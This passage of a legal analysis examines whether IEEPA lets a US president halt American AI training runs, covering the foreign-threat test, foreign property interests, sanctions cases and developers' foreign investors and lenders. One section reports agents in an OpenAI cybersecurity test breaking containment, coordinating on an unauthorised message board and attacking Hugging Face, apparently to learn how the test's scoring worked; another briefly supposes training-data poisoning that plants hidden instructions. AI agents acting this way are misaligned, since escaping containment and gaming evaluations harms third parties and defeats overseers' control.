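How much weight this ruling carries is uncertain. On appeal, the government argued in its *Opening Brief* (2025) that IEEPA clearly authorised the trafficking tariffs. The Federal Circuit's majority ruled against the government without addressing the phrase "deal with", holding that the power to "regulate" importation did not extend to tariffs of this kind. The Supreme Court then held that IEEPA authorises no tariffs at all, so no higher court has approved or rejected the direct-link test. The Court of International Trade heard the case because it concerned tariffs. An AI company would normally sue in a federal district court, which would not have to follow the ruling.

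The Federal Circuit dissenters did answer it, writing that IEEPA does not contain the word "direct" and that "deal with" concerns the effect the president intends. In their view, a measure must aim to reduce the threat and must not be so overbroad that a court can reliably infer some other purpose. They cited *Dames & Moore*, in which the Supreme Court accepted the use of frozen Iranian assets as a "bargaining chip" for the release of hostages, although the assets had done no harm. They also noted that Canada and Mexico had promptly taken steps against trafficking, after which the president paused the tariffs on them.

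The dissenters' reading fits the history of sanctions better, because sanctions usually work through pressure. Freezing a government's bank accounts rarely stops its missile programme physically. But even this reading gives limited help to a president who wants to halt an American training run, because the halt would burden an American developer. In the dissenters' examples, the pressure fell on the foreign countries whose behaviour the president wanted to change.

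### Theft and copying of American models

Suppose a foreign state is trying to steal the weights of a model that an American company is training. The threat clearly has a foreign source, and IEEPA's chapter of the U.S. Code already includes sections on cyber-espionage and the theft of Americans' trade secrets. Foreign thieves would endanger Company B as much as Company A.

A halt would also have a real connection to the threat, because nobody can steal a model that was never trained. This makes it more like the dam in the court's example than like a tariff. The company would object that a halt would shut down the victim of the theft, and that sanctions on the thieves or better security would address the problem without stopping the work. But IEEPA does not require the president to choose the mildest measure, and the Court of International Trade did not add that requirement.

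The scope of the order would matter more. An order halting every large training run in the country, including runs at companies with excellent security, would suggest that the president's real concern was the models themselves. Even the dissenters would infer another purpose from such overbreadth. An order that paused a run only until the developer could protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service would be much easier to defend. Its weakness as a safety measure is that a company could end the halt by improving its security, however dangerous the model might be in the company's own hands.

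Copying through mass querying provides a weaker basis for a halt. A developer can train its own model on a rival model's answers to a very large number of questions, a method known as distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. This threat comes from abroad as much as theft does.

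But the copying happens after a company has made a model available. The Chinese laboratories needed accounts, and they could not have queried a model still in training and closed to customers. Halting a new training run would leave existing models open to copying. It would deprive the copiers of a better model later, but the developer could also do that by denying them access to the new model. Restrictions on accounts and access address distillation much more directly than a halt.

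### Foreign criminals and foreign rivals

People abroad can use an American model to attack the United States. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to try to break into about thirty organisations. President Obama's cyber emergency would cover attacks of this kind. Using an American tool does not give such an attack an American source, because the people directing it are foreign.

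The obvious response is to sanction the attackers and close their accounts. Halting the next training run does neither, and the attackers could keep using their current models. A president could argue that the next model would be much more capable and that no system for screening users is reliable. That argument is stronger if the developer plans to publish the weights, since closing an account does not stop someone who has downloaded the model. Even then, the danger comes from publication, which the president could address without stopping the training.

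American criminals can also misuse a model, so if the declared threat is misuse in general, much of its source is domestic. If the president limits the threat to foreign misuse, a total halt on training covers much more than the threat.

An emergency based on a race with foreign developers has a closer precedent. President Biden's 2023 restrictions on investment in Chinese technology companies rested on an emergency declared over the progress of countries of concern in sensitive technologies, including AI. PolicyRisk's *U.S. Renews Tech Threat Emergency to Foil Foreign Foes* (2025) reports that the emergency was extended to 9 August 2026. A president can therefore declare an emergency over foreign progress in AI. But those restrictions were meant to slow the foreign countries down, while an order to stop American companies from training would, on the usual view of the race, help foreign competitors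 catch up.

Using IEEPA to halt American AI training would also fit poorly with recent policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the executive order of 2 June 2026 describes AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. One of the order's two goals is to accelerate American innovation. A later president could abandon that policy, but would still have to explain how slowing American development deals with a threat from a foreign rival.

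One of two possible explanations is that foreign developers learn from American models, so slowing frontier development in the United States might slow them too. This is somewhat persuasive where they depend heavily on copying, but it again leaves unexplained why restrictions on copying would not be enough.

The other explanation is an international agreement. If China agreed to stop its largest training runs on condition that the United States did the same, halting American runs would help reduce the foreign threat. The Federal Circuit dissenters' reasoning could support this, since they accepted measures that serve as bargaining chips. The Court of International Trade might not accept it, because the halt would work only through another government's response. A president would have a stronger case with a signed agreement than with a hope that China would follow the American example.

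### Loss of control and the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began in a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's agents. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They appeared to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

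A halt to OpenAI's training and testing would have addressed this danger more directly than any of the foreign threats. But a foreign source for the danger is very hard to find. An American company built the agents, designed the test and failed to contain them. The agents were not following a foreign attacker's instructions.

The incident did have foreign connections. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, but its founders are French and developers all over the world use it. An attack on it could harm foreign users and embarrass the United States abroad. These facts help to show a threat to foreign policy, one of the interests IEEPA protects. However, they concern the victims of the break-in and do not show that its source was outside the United States.

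The government could instead point to the model's foreign inputs, since large American models run on chips made mostly in Taiwan and their training data comes from many countries. But the chips did not cause the agents to break out of the test. If an ordinary foreign component were enough to make a threat foreign, a crash involving an American car with a Korean battery would have a foreign source. The supplier emergencies do not support such a loose standard, because there the president was concerned that a foreign adversary might exploit the equipment.

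On different facts, loss of control could have a foreign source. A foreign intelligence service might slip poisoned data into an American company's training set so that the finished model obeyed hidden instructions. Halting the run until the company had removed the data would then deal directly with a threat from abroad, without much difficulty under either reading of "deal with." The government would have a strong case under section 1701, but it would need evidence of sabotage, and the sabotage would not justify stopping an uncontaminated run.

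### A worldwide danger as a foreign threat

A president who lacked such evidence could define the threat more broadly, as the danger that advanced AI will escape human control anywhere in the world. Developers in China and elsewhere are also training powerful models, so much of that danger comes from abroad. Section 1701 requires only a "substantial part" of the threat to be foreign. It also allows the president to deal with "the threat" as a whole, and does not expressly require the order to address the foreign part. On this reading, a president could halt an American training run because it contributes to an international threat.

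Presidents have for decades declared emergencies over threats with both foreign and domestic causes, and the trade emergency combined foreign policies with American economic weaknesses. AI risks also cross borders easily. A system that escaped in one country could copy itself to computers in another, and foreign competition may lead American developers to take less care. A court inclined to defer to the president might accept that these risks form one connected threat and decline to divide it by country.

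The main objection is that the foreign-threat requirement would exclude hardly anything, because almost any domestic danger becomes partly foreign when a president describes it broadly enough. Other countries have unsafe factories, bank failures and inflation too. Roosevelt could have kept his controls on instalment credit by describing the inflation of 1941 as a worldwide problem.

If no foreign state or criminal were trying to steal American weights, the president would have no foreign theft to prevent. But OpenAI's agents could still break out of a badly contained test even if every foreign laboratory closed tomorrow, and halting OpenAI's run would leave a Chinese laboratory's run as dangerous as before. The two runs seem to pose two threats of the same kind, one American and one foreign, and combining them in one declaration does not change the source of either. IEEPA's rule that each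 new threat needs its own declaration also suggests that Congress expected presidents to define threats specifically.

The text of section 1701 does not settle the matter, and no court has ruled on how broadly a president may define a threat to make it foreign. The objection still seems stronger for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. To overcome it, the government would need to show that foreign conduct contributed substantially to the danger from the American run itself, for instance by proving that competition from a foreign laboratory led the company to drop a particular safeguard. Even then, a court might conclude that the source of the danger was the company's own decision to drop it.

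## The requirement of a foreign interest in property

A president who can show a foreign threat must also identify property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A foreign state's plan to steal a model does not create such an interest. How much of an American developer's equipment qualifies depends mainly on how broadly a court interprets "interest".

### The wording of section 1702(a)(1)(B)

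The power is a single long sentence. The table divides the current version, from the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, into its parts.

| Part | Wording, shortened | In a training run |
|---|---|---|
| What the president may do | Investigate, regulate, "direct and compel", nullify, void, "prevent or prohibit" | Order a halt, or allow the run on conditions |
| Acts an order may cover | Acquiring, holding, using, moving, importing, exporting or dealing in property, or exercising rights over it | Running chips, copying weights |
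| Which property | "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest" | Depends on who has a stake in the chips, weights or contracts |
| Jurisdiction | "by any person, or with respect to any property" within US jurisdiction | An American developer and a data centre in Texas both qualify |

In the U.S. Supreme Court's tariff decision, Justice Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction in this paragraph of IEEPA, which combine into 99 possible actions. A president would need one of these, prohibiting the use of property, to stop a company from running its chips. Kagan described all the listed transactions as involving foreign property.

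IEEPA sets no minimum size for the foreign interest, and the foreigner who holds it need not be hostile, so a Canadian pensioner's interest counts as much as an Iranian ministry's. OFAC rarely has to rely on the interest of a harmless foreigner, because most sanctions orders identify a hostile government or group and block any property in which that target has an interest. An order halting AI training, however, might have to rely on the interest of a foreigner whom the government does not accuse of any wrongdoing.

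The end of the sentence is ambiguous. The words "by any person, or with respect to any property ..." follow the foreign-interest requirement. A reader could take the "or" to mean that the president can act either on property with a foreign interest or on any property within US jurisdiction. On that reading, a president could forbid Company B to use its chips in Texas, which are within US jurisdiction, without finding anything foreign about them, and the foreign-interest requirement would not limit the president's power.

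BRB Management, a small business with retail stores, argued against this reading in an October 2025 friend-of-the-court brief in the tariff case. It said that splitting the sentence at the "or" leaves a first half about property in which a foreigner has an interest "by any person", which makes no sense. The same closing words appear in paragraph (A), on currency and bank transfers, where they do not create a power over all American property. BRB also argued that the split would let the president void any purchase in the country or compel any transfer, and that Congress could not constitutionally delegate so general a power.

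The phrase makes sense as a rule about jurisdiction, requiring US law to have authority over either the person or the property. An American bank must obey an order about an Iranian deposit at its London branch, and a Swiss trader must obey one about Iranian money in New York. In both cases, there must still be a foreign interest in the property.

The statute's earlier layout removes most of the remaining doubt. In the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* (2000), the phrase was on its own line below paragraphs (A) and (B) and qualified both. TWEA has the same layout in the U.S. Code. In October 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act added paragraph (C), on confiscation, and moved the phrase up into the ends of (A) and (B). Congress drafted the change carelessly, leaving out a closing quotation mark and getting IEEPA's name wrong, so the Code's editors had to follow its "probable intent". Congress is unlikely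 to have meant this move to give the president power over all property in the United States.

The government has also not used the wider reading when it would have helped. After the September 11 attacks, an Illinois charity argued that no foreigner had an interest in its assets. Government lawyers could have replied that the assets only had to be within US jurisdiction, but they argued instead that foreigners did have an interest.

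### Present and past interests

Section 1702(a)(1)(B) covers property in which a foreigner "has" an interest. Section 1702(a)(2), which lets the president demand records, covers property in which a foreigner "has or has had any interest". BRB argued that Congress knew how to include past interests and chose not to for the main power. Courts usually give weight to a difference in wording like this within a single section. BRB added that even OFAC's regulations do not extend the power to past interests.

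The difference matters for AI hardware because a manufacturer in Taiwan once had an interest in most of the AI chips in American data centres. That past interest may be enough to demand records, but it is not enough to halt training. The power to demand records accompanies the powers in paragraph (1), so a president could not use it entirely on its own. But a president already using IEEPA in an AI emergency could perhaps make even Company B report under oath how many imported chips it has and where it got them.

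### Powers that need no foreign interest

In paragraph (A), the statute requires a foreign interest only for bank transfers, although BRB states that everything in the paragraph requires one. The president's powers over foreign exchange, and over the import and export of currency and securities, have no such condition. They are still international because each concerns foreign money or something crossing the border.

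The unconditional powers in paragraph (A) could make it harder to finance a training run. A developer that sells new shares to investors abroad may be exporting securities, and one that pays a Japanese supplier in yen needs foreign exchange. A president could block both transactions, which might delay a company that was still raising money or buying equipment. But a company that already has its chips pays for electricity and staff in dollars. Company B also raises its money in the United States, so these powers would barely affect it.

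### How OFAC defines "property" and "interest"

IEEPA does not define "property" or "interest". OFAC repeats its own definitions, with little change, in the regulations for each sanctions programme. Its definition of property includes money, debts, shares, goods, land, leases, patents, insurance policies, "services of any nature whatsoever" and "contracts of any nature whatsoever". It ends with any other property, tangible or intangible, and any interest in it, "present, future or contingent".

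The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, filed in the Illinois charity's case in 2003, quotes the definition of an interest as "an interest of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect".

Nearly everything a developer uses in a training run is property under the first definition, and even the weights would count as intangible property under the catch-all. A developer would therefore have little chance of persuading OFAC that its assets were not property, and would have to argue instead about who had an interest in them.

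The second definition gives less guidance because it is circular. Its most useful word is "indirect", which allows OFAC to look past the nominal owner to someone who holds an interest through that owner. The first definition also widens the power by including "future or contingent" interests, such as an option to buy a building next year or a right that arises only if a borrower defaults.

### Two charities and the meaning of "interest"

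In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that worked in about 25 places abroad, while it investigated whether the charity supported terrorism. OFAC designated the charity as a terrorist organisation in October 2002. The charity argued that IEEPA could never apply to a company with an American charter, because such a company is an American citizen and owns everything in its accounts, so no foreigner has an interest in them.

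In *Global Relief Foundation, Inc. v. O'Neill*, Easterbrook (2002) wrote for the federal appeals court in Chicago and agreed that the charity was American. Two of its three directors were foreign, but a company's citizenship does not depend on its directors or shareholders. He still rejected the charity's conclusion, because he thought IEEPA was concerned with beneficial interests. A person has a beneficial interest in property if others hold or use it for that person's benefit, even if somebody else has legal title.

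Easterbrook gave the example of Osama bin Laden putting money in an Illinois trust, with instructions to spend it on weapons for al-Qaeda. An American bank would be the legal owner, but the money would be just as dangerous. The same would be true if al-Qaeda transferred its funds to a company it had set up in Delaware. Easterbrook concluded that courts should look at "how assets could be controlled and used". Global Relief operated abroad and spent its money on people who were not US citizens, so foreigners had an interest in its assets.

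Easterbrook wrote that a foreign beneficial interest does not by itself justify a freeze, and he left the lower court to examine whether the charity supported terrorism. President Bush's order covered terrorists and their supporters, so the Treasury needed evidence of support as well as a foreign interest. Judge Cudahy agreed with the result but warned that the idea of an interest could be "tenuous" in some cases and should be applied carefully.

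The Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity that the Treasury accused of raising money for the Palestinian group Hamas, argued more narrowly that a foreigner's interest must be legally enforceable. Hamas could not have sued the foundation for its donations. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument too in *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), holding that the word "any" in IEEPA was broad enough to include an interest that the holder could not enforce.

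Under these cases, the government can find a foreign interest much more easily than it could under an ownership test. If a Chinese agency had secretly paid for Company B's training run and was to receive the weights, the agency would have a beneficial interest even though all the documents named Company B as the owner. The government would need evidence of the arrangement but would not need to show that the agency could enforce it in court.

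The two cases support the government's position much less when there is no hidden sponsor. Both charities were raising or spending money for people abroad, while an ordinary AI developer runs its chips for its own business. Easterbrook's examples all concerned assets that foreigners controlled or that someone was holding for them. He did write that the charity's funds were covered because they benefited non-citizens, and a government lawyer could quote that line against any company whose products help people abroad. But that reading would also cover an American university that teaches foreign students. Company A's foreign shareholders raise a harder problem, because they share in its profits but do not control its chips.

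### Tornado Cash and the meaning of "property"

In August 2022 OFAC designated Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service that North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen money. Users paid coins into a common pool and later withdrew the same amount to a different address, which made it hard for outsiders to connect the deposit to the withdrawal. The service used smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them an instruction. In 2020 the developers had permanently given up control of at least twenty of these programs, and after that nobody could change or remove them.

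Six users sued, including a man who had wanted to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that OFAC had exceeded its authority by blocking the unchangeable programs (Willett, 2024). The court reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that nobody could own these programs in any meaningful sense.

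The programs also fell outside OFAC's own definition of property, as 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) explains. That definition includes contracts, but inversecondemnation (2024), a blog on property law, notes that the court did not treat the programs as contracts just because they are called "smart contracts". A contract needs at least two parties, and these programs had one. Willett acknowledged that the government had good reason to worry about money laundering, but left it to Congress to update IEEPA. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

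The holding itself would do little for an AI developer, since chips, buildings and ordinary contracts all have owners. The weights of a model in training also differ from the Tornado Cash programs, because the developer can change, license or delete them and keep everyone else from using them. The comparison becomes stronger once a developer has published the weights and thousands of people have copied them, because nobody can then withdraw them. But a president trying to halt a training run would be acting before that point.

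The court's treatment of OFAC's regulations is more useful to a developer. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 case, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute until the Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code*, the Fifth Circuit relied on *Loper Bright* when it held that the trial judge was wrong to give OFAC's definition of property "heightened deference".

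A court following *Van Loon* would also interpret "interest" for itself. If OFAC issued a regulation saying that a foreign manufacturer keeps an interest in every chip it has ever sold, the court would decide whether IEEPA allowed that. The government would answer that IEEPA expressly lets the president issue "regulations prescribing definitions", and that *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to delegate the definition of a term. This is a reasonable argument for giving OFAC some room on borderline cases, but it would not justify a definition that covered property in which no foreign party had any stake.

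### Whether foreign sellers keep an interest in what they sell

The states that challenged President Trump's tariffs also argued that a foreign manufacturer often no longer "has" an interest in its goods when the tariff falls due, because it has sold them before they reach an American port. The Department of Justice answered in its *Reply Brief for Appellants* (July 2025) that an interest need not involve ownership or possession. It cited *Holy Land*, where Hamas had an interest in money that it hoped to receive. It added that foreign firms have a "similarly obvious interest" in the merchandise they are selling, whether or not they still own a particular item.

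BRB replied that the foreign interest must be real and present. It read *Holy Land* differently, arguing that Hamas was already the intended beneficiary of the donations when the Treasury froze them, while an exporter who has sold its goods has no remaining interest in them. BRB also pointed out that under most of the usual terms of international sales, the risk of loss passes to the buyer before the goods reach the United States, often when they are loaded on a ship at the foreign port. When ownership passes depends on the contract, but it is frequently when the seller hands the goods to the carrier. The duty to pay a tariff arises only when the goods arrive in the United States.

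BRB mainly objected that the government's reading has no obvious limit. If a seller's commercial hopes count as an interest, that interest might continue while the goods are on a shop's shelves and even after a customer takes them home. Under that reading, a foreigner who often shops on Amazon might have an interest in Amazon. A president could control any American house whose mortgage a foreign investor had bought, any business insured by Lloyd's of London, and any company with a single foreign shareholder.

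This objection is persuasive, but BRB's own test is too narrow in places. BRB wrote at one point that IEEPA gives the president no power over the property of US citizens, which conflicts with *Global Relief*, where an American corporation owned all the assets. Elsewhere BRB accepted ownership, possession and "other cognizable rights" as interests, which fits the cases better. BRB would also have excluded contingent liens, although a lien is a legal right in the property itself and often lets a lender force a sale.

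Under BRB's reading, IEEPA does not cover goods that Americans already own, but the president could still maintain an embargo by forbidding Americans to buy the goods. Otherwise, an importer could buy oil from a sanctioned country, take ownership at the foreign port, and bring it home legally. The seller still owns the oil when the importer agrees to buy it, and "acquisition" is one of the acts that IEEPA covers. An embargo can therefore work even if a seller does not keep an interest forever.

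No court settled the dispute. BRB noted that the government did not repeat its argument about sellers in its main Supreme Court brief. The Court then decided the case on another ground and declined to set the limits of the president's power to regulate imports. The word "has" and the two charity cases fit best with a position between the two sides, in which the foreigner must have some stake in the particular property at the time of the order, but the stake need not amount to ownership.

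### Imported chips and leased chips

Suppose Company B bought its chips two years ago from an American server maker. The server maker had bought them from Nvidia, an American chip designer, and Nvidia had bought them from a manufacturer in Taiwan. Every buyer has paid. On BRB's reading, the manufacturer once had an interest in the chips but has none now, so the president cannot forbid Company B from using them.

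The government's reading probably leads to the same result, although a government lawyer would resist that conclusion. The Department of Justice wrote about merchandise that foreign firms "are selling". A firm shipping goods to an American port may well have a stake in whether they get through, but it has much less of a stake in chips that have been running in Texas for two years. The manufacturer would like to sell more chips, but new orders would not give it an interest in the old ones.

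Other connections to the manufacturer are also weak. A warranty is the buyer's claim against the seller, so it gives the seller no claim on the chip. Foreign companies may own patents on parts of the design, but the Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that a patent owner's patent rights in an item end when the owner sells it, even abroad.

The requirement may be easier to meet for chips that a company has not yet received. If the company is buying directly from a foreign seller, the seller owns the chips until title passes and may keep a security interest in them until the buyer pays, so a president could forbid the purchase on either reading. A ban would not stop a training run on chips the company already has, but it could prevent a larger run from starting. It would work less well if American distributors already had large stocks in the country, because BRB's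 reading would not cover sales between two American companies.

Chips leased from a foreign owner are the easiest case for the government. Suppose a Japanese leasing company owns the chips in a Texas data centre, and an American developer pays a monthly fee to use them. Ownership is the clearest form of interest, so both readings allow the president to prohibit the developer from using the chips, even though the chips are in Texas and the developer is American.

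The developer could try to remove the foreign interest by buying the chips, but it would have to do so before the president acted, because an order could prohibit buying them from their foreign owner as well as using them. The government does not have to give warning. Easterbrook held that it could freeze assets without a prior hearing in an emergency, because a warning would let an enemy move them out of the country. That reason applies poorly to racks of leased chips in Texas, but a developer would still be unwise to count on a warning.

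A company that expected an order to halt training could therefore make itself harder to reach by owning its chips outright, though this would not make its model any safer. A president might easily stop a cautious developer that leased its chips from a Japanese company but be unable to stop a reckless one that owned them.

### Company B

Company B has no foreign owners, lenders or customers, and no foreign person retains an interest in its chips. On the better reading of IEEPA, the president cannot order it to stop using the chips. Government lawyers would still look for other foreign connections and would probably find some, because almost every large company has them.

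Company B's insurer might have passed part of the risk to Lloyd's of London. But an insurer mainly has a duty to pay if something goes wrong, and BRB used this example to show how far the government's reading could go.

Some of Company B's researchers are probably foreign nationals, and OFAC's definition of property covers their employment contracts, in which they have an obvious interest. A president could therefore argue that IEEPA allows him to stop the company from employing them, which might badly disrupt a training run that depended on a few specialists. But an interest in an employment contract is not an interest in the company's chips, which the remaining staff could keep running.

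Software is a bigger problem for Company B. Its computers almost certainly run Linux, a free operating system written by thousands of people around the world. The contributors or their employers generally keep the copyright in the code they wrote, and many of these copyright holders are foreign. Their interest exists now and a court would protect it, so it seems to satisfy even BRB's stricter test. Company B also uses the code whenever it uses the chips. A president could therefore argue that IEEPA allows an order against running Linux for AI training. Replacing the operating system across a large data centre would take time.

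This argument would let a president regulate nearly any business in the country, because almost every American bank, hospital and factory also uses software with some foreign authors. Congress's removal of purely domestic transactions from the emergency power in 1977 would then have had almost no effect. A court would also ask how a ban on Linux dealt with a foreign threat, unless the threat came from the software. Judges who doubted that the word "regulate" included a power to set tariffs would probably be just as doubtful that a foreign programmer's copyright gave the president a power to halt AI training.

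Even so, the wording of IEEPA does not clearly exclude the argument, since it requires only "any interest" and sets no minimum. To reject the argument, a court would have to read a limit into those words, such as a requirement that the foreign interest be substantial or that the order relate to the foreigner who holds it. The appeals courts in the cases above did not need such a rule. Both charities were raising or spending money for people abroad, so the foreign interest was central to their work, and the Tornado Cash programs were not property.

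## Foreign investors and lenders

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have foreign shareholders, and foreign banks lend money for some of the buildings that house American AI chips. In this respect, the real companies resemble Company A much more than Company B. But a president would need to control a company's chips or model weights to stop a training run, and a foreigner who owns shares in the company does not necessarily have an interest in either. A lender can have a stronger legal connection to the chips or weights than a shareholder does, even if it has put in much less money.

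### Who owns the developers

Anthropic has disclosed the most, because it became a public company in November 2026. Two of its largest shareholders are American. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to figures from the final prospectus reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Seven of its suppliers also bought $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one (Anthropic, 2026). The only foreign company among them was TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. It paid $500 million for about 6 million of some 13.2 billion shares (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*), which is less than 0.05% of the company.

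Foreign state funds have invested much more. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February with Coatue, an American firm, and helped lead the next round in May (GIC, 2026). Other investors in the May round included Singapore's Temasek, Abu Dhabi's MGX, Britain's Baillie Gifford and Canada's Brookfield (GIC, 2026). The National (2026) reported that the May round raised $65 billion and valued Anthropic at $965 billion after the investment.

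Based on these figures, the February investors together received about 8% of the company and the May investors about 7%. Both groups included many Americans, so each foreign fund probably got a few per cent at most from these rounds, although GIC had also bought shares earlier. Total foreign ownership is harder to estimate, and it now changes daily because anyone abroad with a brokerage account can buy the stock.

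Foreign shareholders have little control over Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a company organised by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the general vote. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. TSMC Partners bought shares that generally carry no vote.

SoftBank of Japan is OpenAI's largest known foreign shareholder. It has paid $64.6 billion for roughly 13% of the company, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* MGX has also invested in OpenAI. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, now owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI had named MGX, the state funds of Qatar and Oman, and Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding among its investors. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026.

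### Who finances the data centres

Anthropic rents most of its computing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's October filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The main suppliers are American. Lichtenberg reports commitments of at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, and Cape Fear Advisors puts the rent on a five-year lease from the chip company Broadcom at about $125.2 billion. Broadcom also helps finance the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes whose interest compounds instead of being payable in cash.

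Any foreign interest in these chips is therefore more likely to belong to the American owner's lenders. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion "in syndication", meaning the lead lenders were selling parts of the financing to others. Foreign banks often buy such parts.

Foreign funding is easier to identify in OpenAI's data centres. Singh notes that SoftBank has committed billions of dollars to sites that OpenAI is expected to use. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan and Japan's largest bank, MUFG, were leading a $38 billion loan for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin linked to OpenAI's expansion.

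### What a shareholder owns

A share usually gives its owner a vote, part of any dividend, and, if the company closes, part of whatever remains after it pays its creditors. It gives no right to the company's equipment. SoftBank's 13% stake in OpenAI does not let it take OpenAI's chips, sell them, or use them as security for a bank loan.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003). Latin American banana workers had sued Dole and other companies over pesticide injuries. Dole brought in two Israeli chemical companies, which claimed the legal protections of a state-owned company because Israel owned them through a chain of other companies. The Court rejected the claim. A shareholder "does not own the corporation's assets", and those assets include any shares the corporation holds in other companies. Israel therefore owned only the first company in the chain. By the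 same reasoning, a Gulf fund with shares in SpaceX does not own xAI, let alone xAI's chips.

*Dole Food* helps an AI developer but does not settle the question under IEEPA. The Court was interpreting the word "owned" in a statute about lawsuits against foreign states, while IEEPA requires only "any interest". The Court observed that Congress uses phrases such as "direct and indirect" when it wants to cover ownership through a chain of companies, and IEEPA contains no such phrase. OFAC's definition of an interest includes one, but a court would decide whether IEEPA supports that definition.

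The government could cite *Kaufman v. Société Internationale* (1952), a case about TWEA, the statute from which Congress took IEEPA's property paragraph. During the Second World War, the United States confiscated the American assets of a Swiss company that it suspected of acting for the German chemical firm I.G. Farben. Some of the company's shareholders were innocent Americans, and the Supreme Court held that they had an interest in the confiscated assets in proportion to their shares. A government lawyer would argue that, by the same reasoning, a Japanese shareholder has an interest in an American company's assets.

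But the Court in *Kaufman* was interpreting a different section of TWEA, which let non-enemies recover confiscated property. It looked past the company's separate legal identity to keep innocent investors from losing their money. Using the same reasoning to give the president control over an American company's equipment would turn a protection for shareholders into a power over their company. The case does show that "interest" can mean more than ownership, and that the rule in *Dole Food* has had exceptions.

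Easterbrook considered companies with foreign shareholders in the Illinois charity's case, while *Dole Food* was still pending. He cited *Sumitomo v. Avagliano* (1982), in which the Supreme Court treated a Japanese company's wholly owned American subsidiary as American under a treaty. He thought foreigners could still have an interest in such a company's property, because his test was who could control and use the assets.

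This approach would cover a developer that a foreign state had set up as a front. It would be much harder to apply to SoftBank's 13% stake in OpenAI, and harder still to TSMC's non-voting shares in Anthropic. These shareholders hope to profit from the chips but cannot decide how they are used. A president could freeze their shares or forbid Americans to buy them, because the shares are clearly foreign property, but this would hurt the investors without stopping the training.

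Cutting off new foreign investment would not stop a training run at a rich company either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its public offering, which brought in another $91.6 billion. Anthropic also had about $800 billion of computing commitments, so a long ban on foreign money might slow its expansion, but it would do little to stop training already under way.

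### OFAC's 50% rule

OFAC treats a company as blocked if one or more blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. For example, a company is blocked if two blocked Russians own 25% each. The rule considers ownership and not control, so a company run by a blocked person who owns 40% of it is not blocked under this rule.

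The government could draw some support from this rule. In its guidance, OFAC considers the blocked owners to have an interest in all the company's property, so it does not treat *Dole Food*'s separation of shareholders from assets as decisive. An owner of half the shares can usually decide, or at least veto, what a company does with its equipment, so the rule also fits Easterbrook's emphasis on control and use.

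When a blocked person owns less than 50% of a company, OFAC normally blocks that person's shares and any dividends but leaves the company free to operate. It advises caution about large minority stakes, and it can designate a company separately if a blocked person controls it. In January 2019 it lifted sanctions on the Russian aluminium producer Rusal and its parent company, En+, after the sanctioned businessman Oleg Deripaska agreed to reduce his stake in En+ from about 70% to about 45%. The agreement also restricted his voting rights and his influence over the board, and he remained blocked. This arrangement suggests that a blocked person's 45% stake does not automatically give OFAC a reason to freeze everything the company owns.

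A stake below OFAC's 50% threshold may still count as an interest under IEEPA. Banks and traders use the threshold to identify which companies an existing order blocks automatically, and OFAC chose it partly because businesses need a clear line. Congress did not put that figure in the statute, so a president could write an order with a lower threshold, and the courts would then have to decide whether IEEPA allowed it.

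It is even less useful as a guide to investors the government has not sanctioned. GIC, SoftBank and Temasek are not blocked, so the 50% rule does not apply to them at any level of ownership. If a president tried to block the property of every foreign shareholder in an AI company, Company A's foreign funds would still hold only 15%, and OFAC's ordinary rule would leave the company itself unblocked. To halt the run through the shareholders, the government would have to argue that 15% was enough after treating 45% as too little in other cases. *Loper Bright* lets courts give weight to a consistent official interpretation of a statute, which would help the company here.

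### Loans and liens

A secured lender has a lien, which is a right in a particular asset that lets the lender take and sell it if the borrower does not pay. Unlike a shareholding, a lien attaches to the asset itself. The American states' commercial code defines a security interest as "an interest in personal property or fixtures", and OFAC's definition of property lists mortgages, pledges and liens. A foreign bank with a lien on a rack of chips therefore has an interest in those chips on almost any reading of IEEPA.

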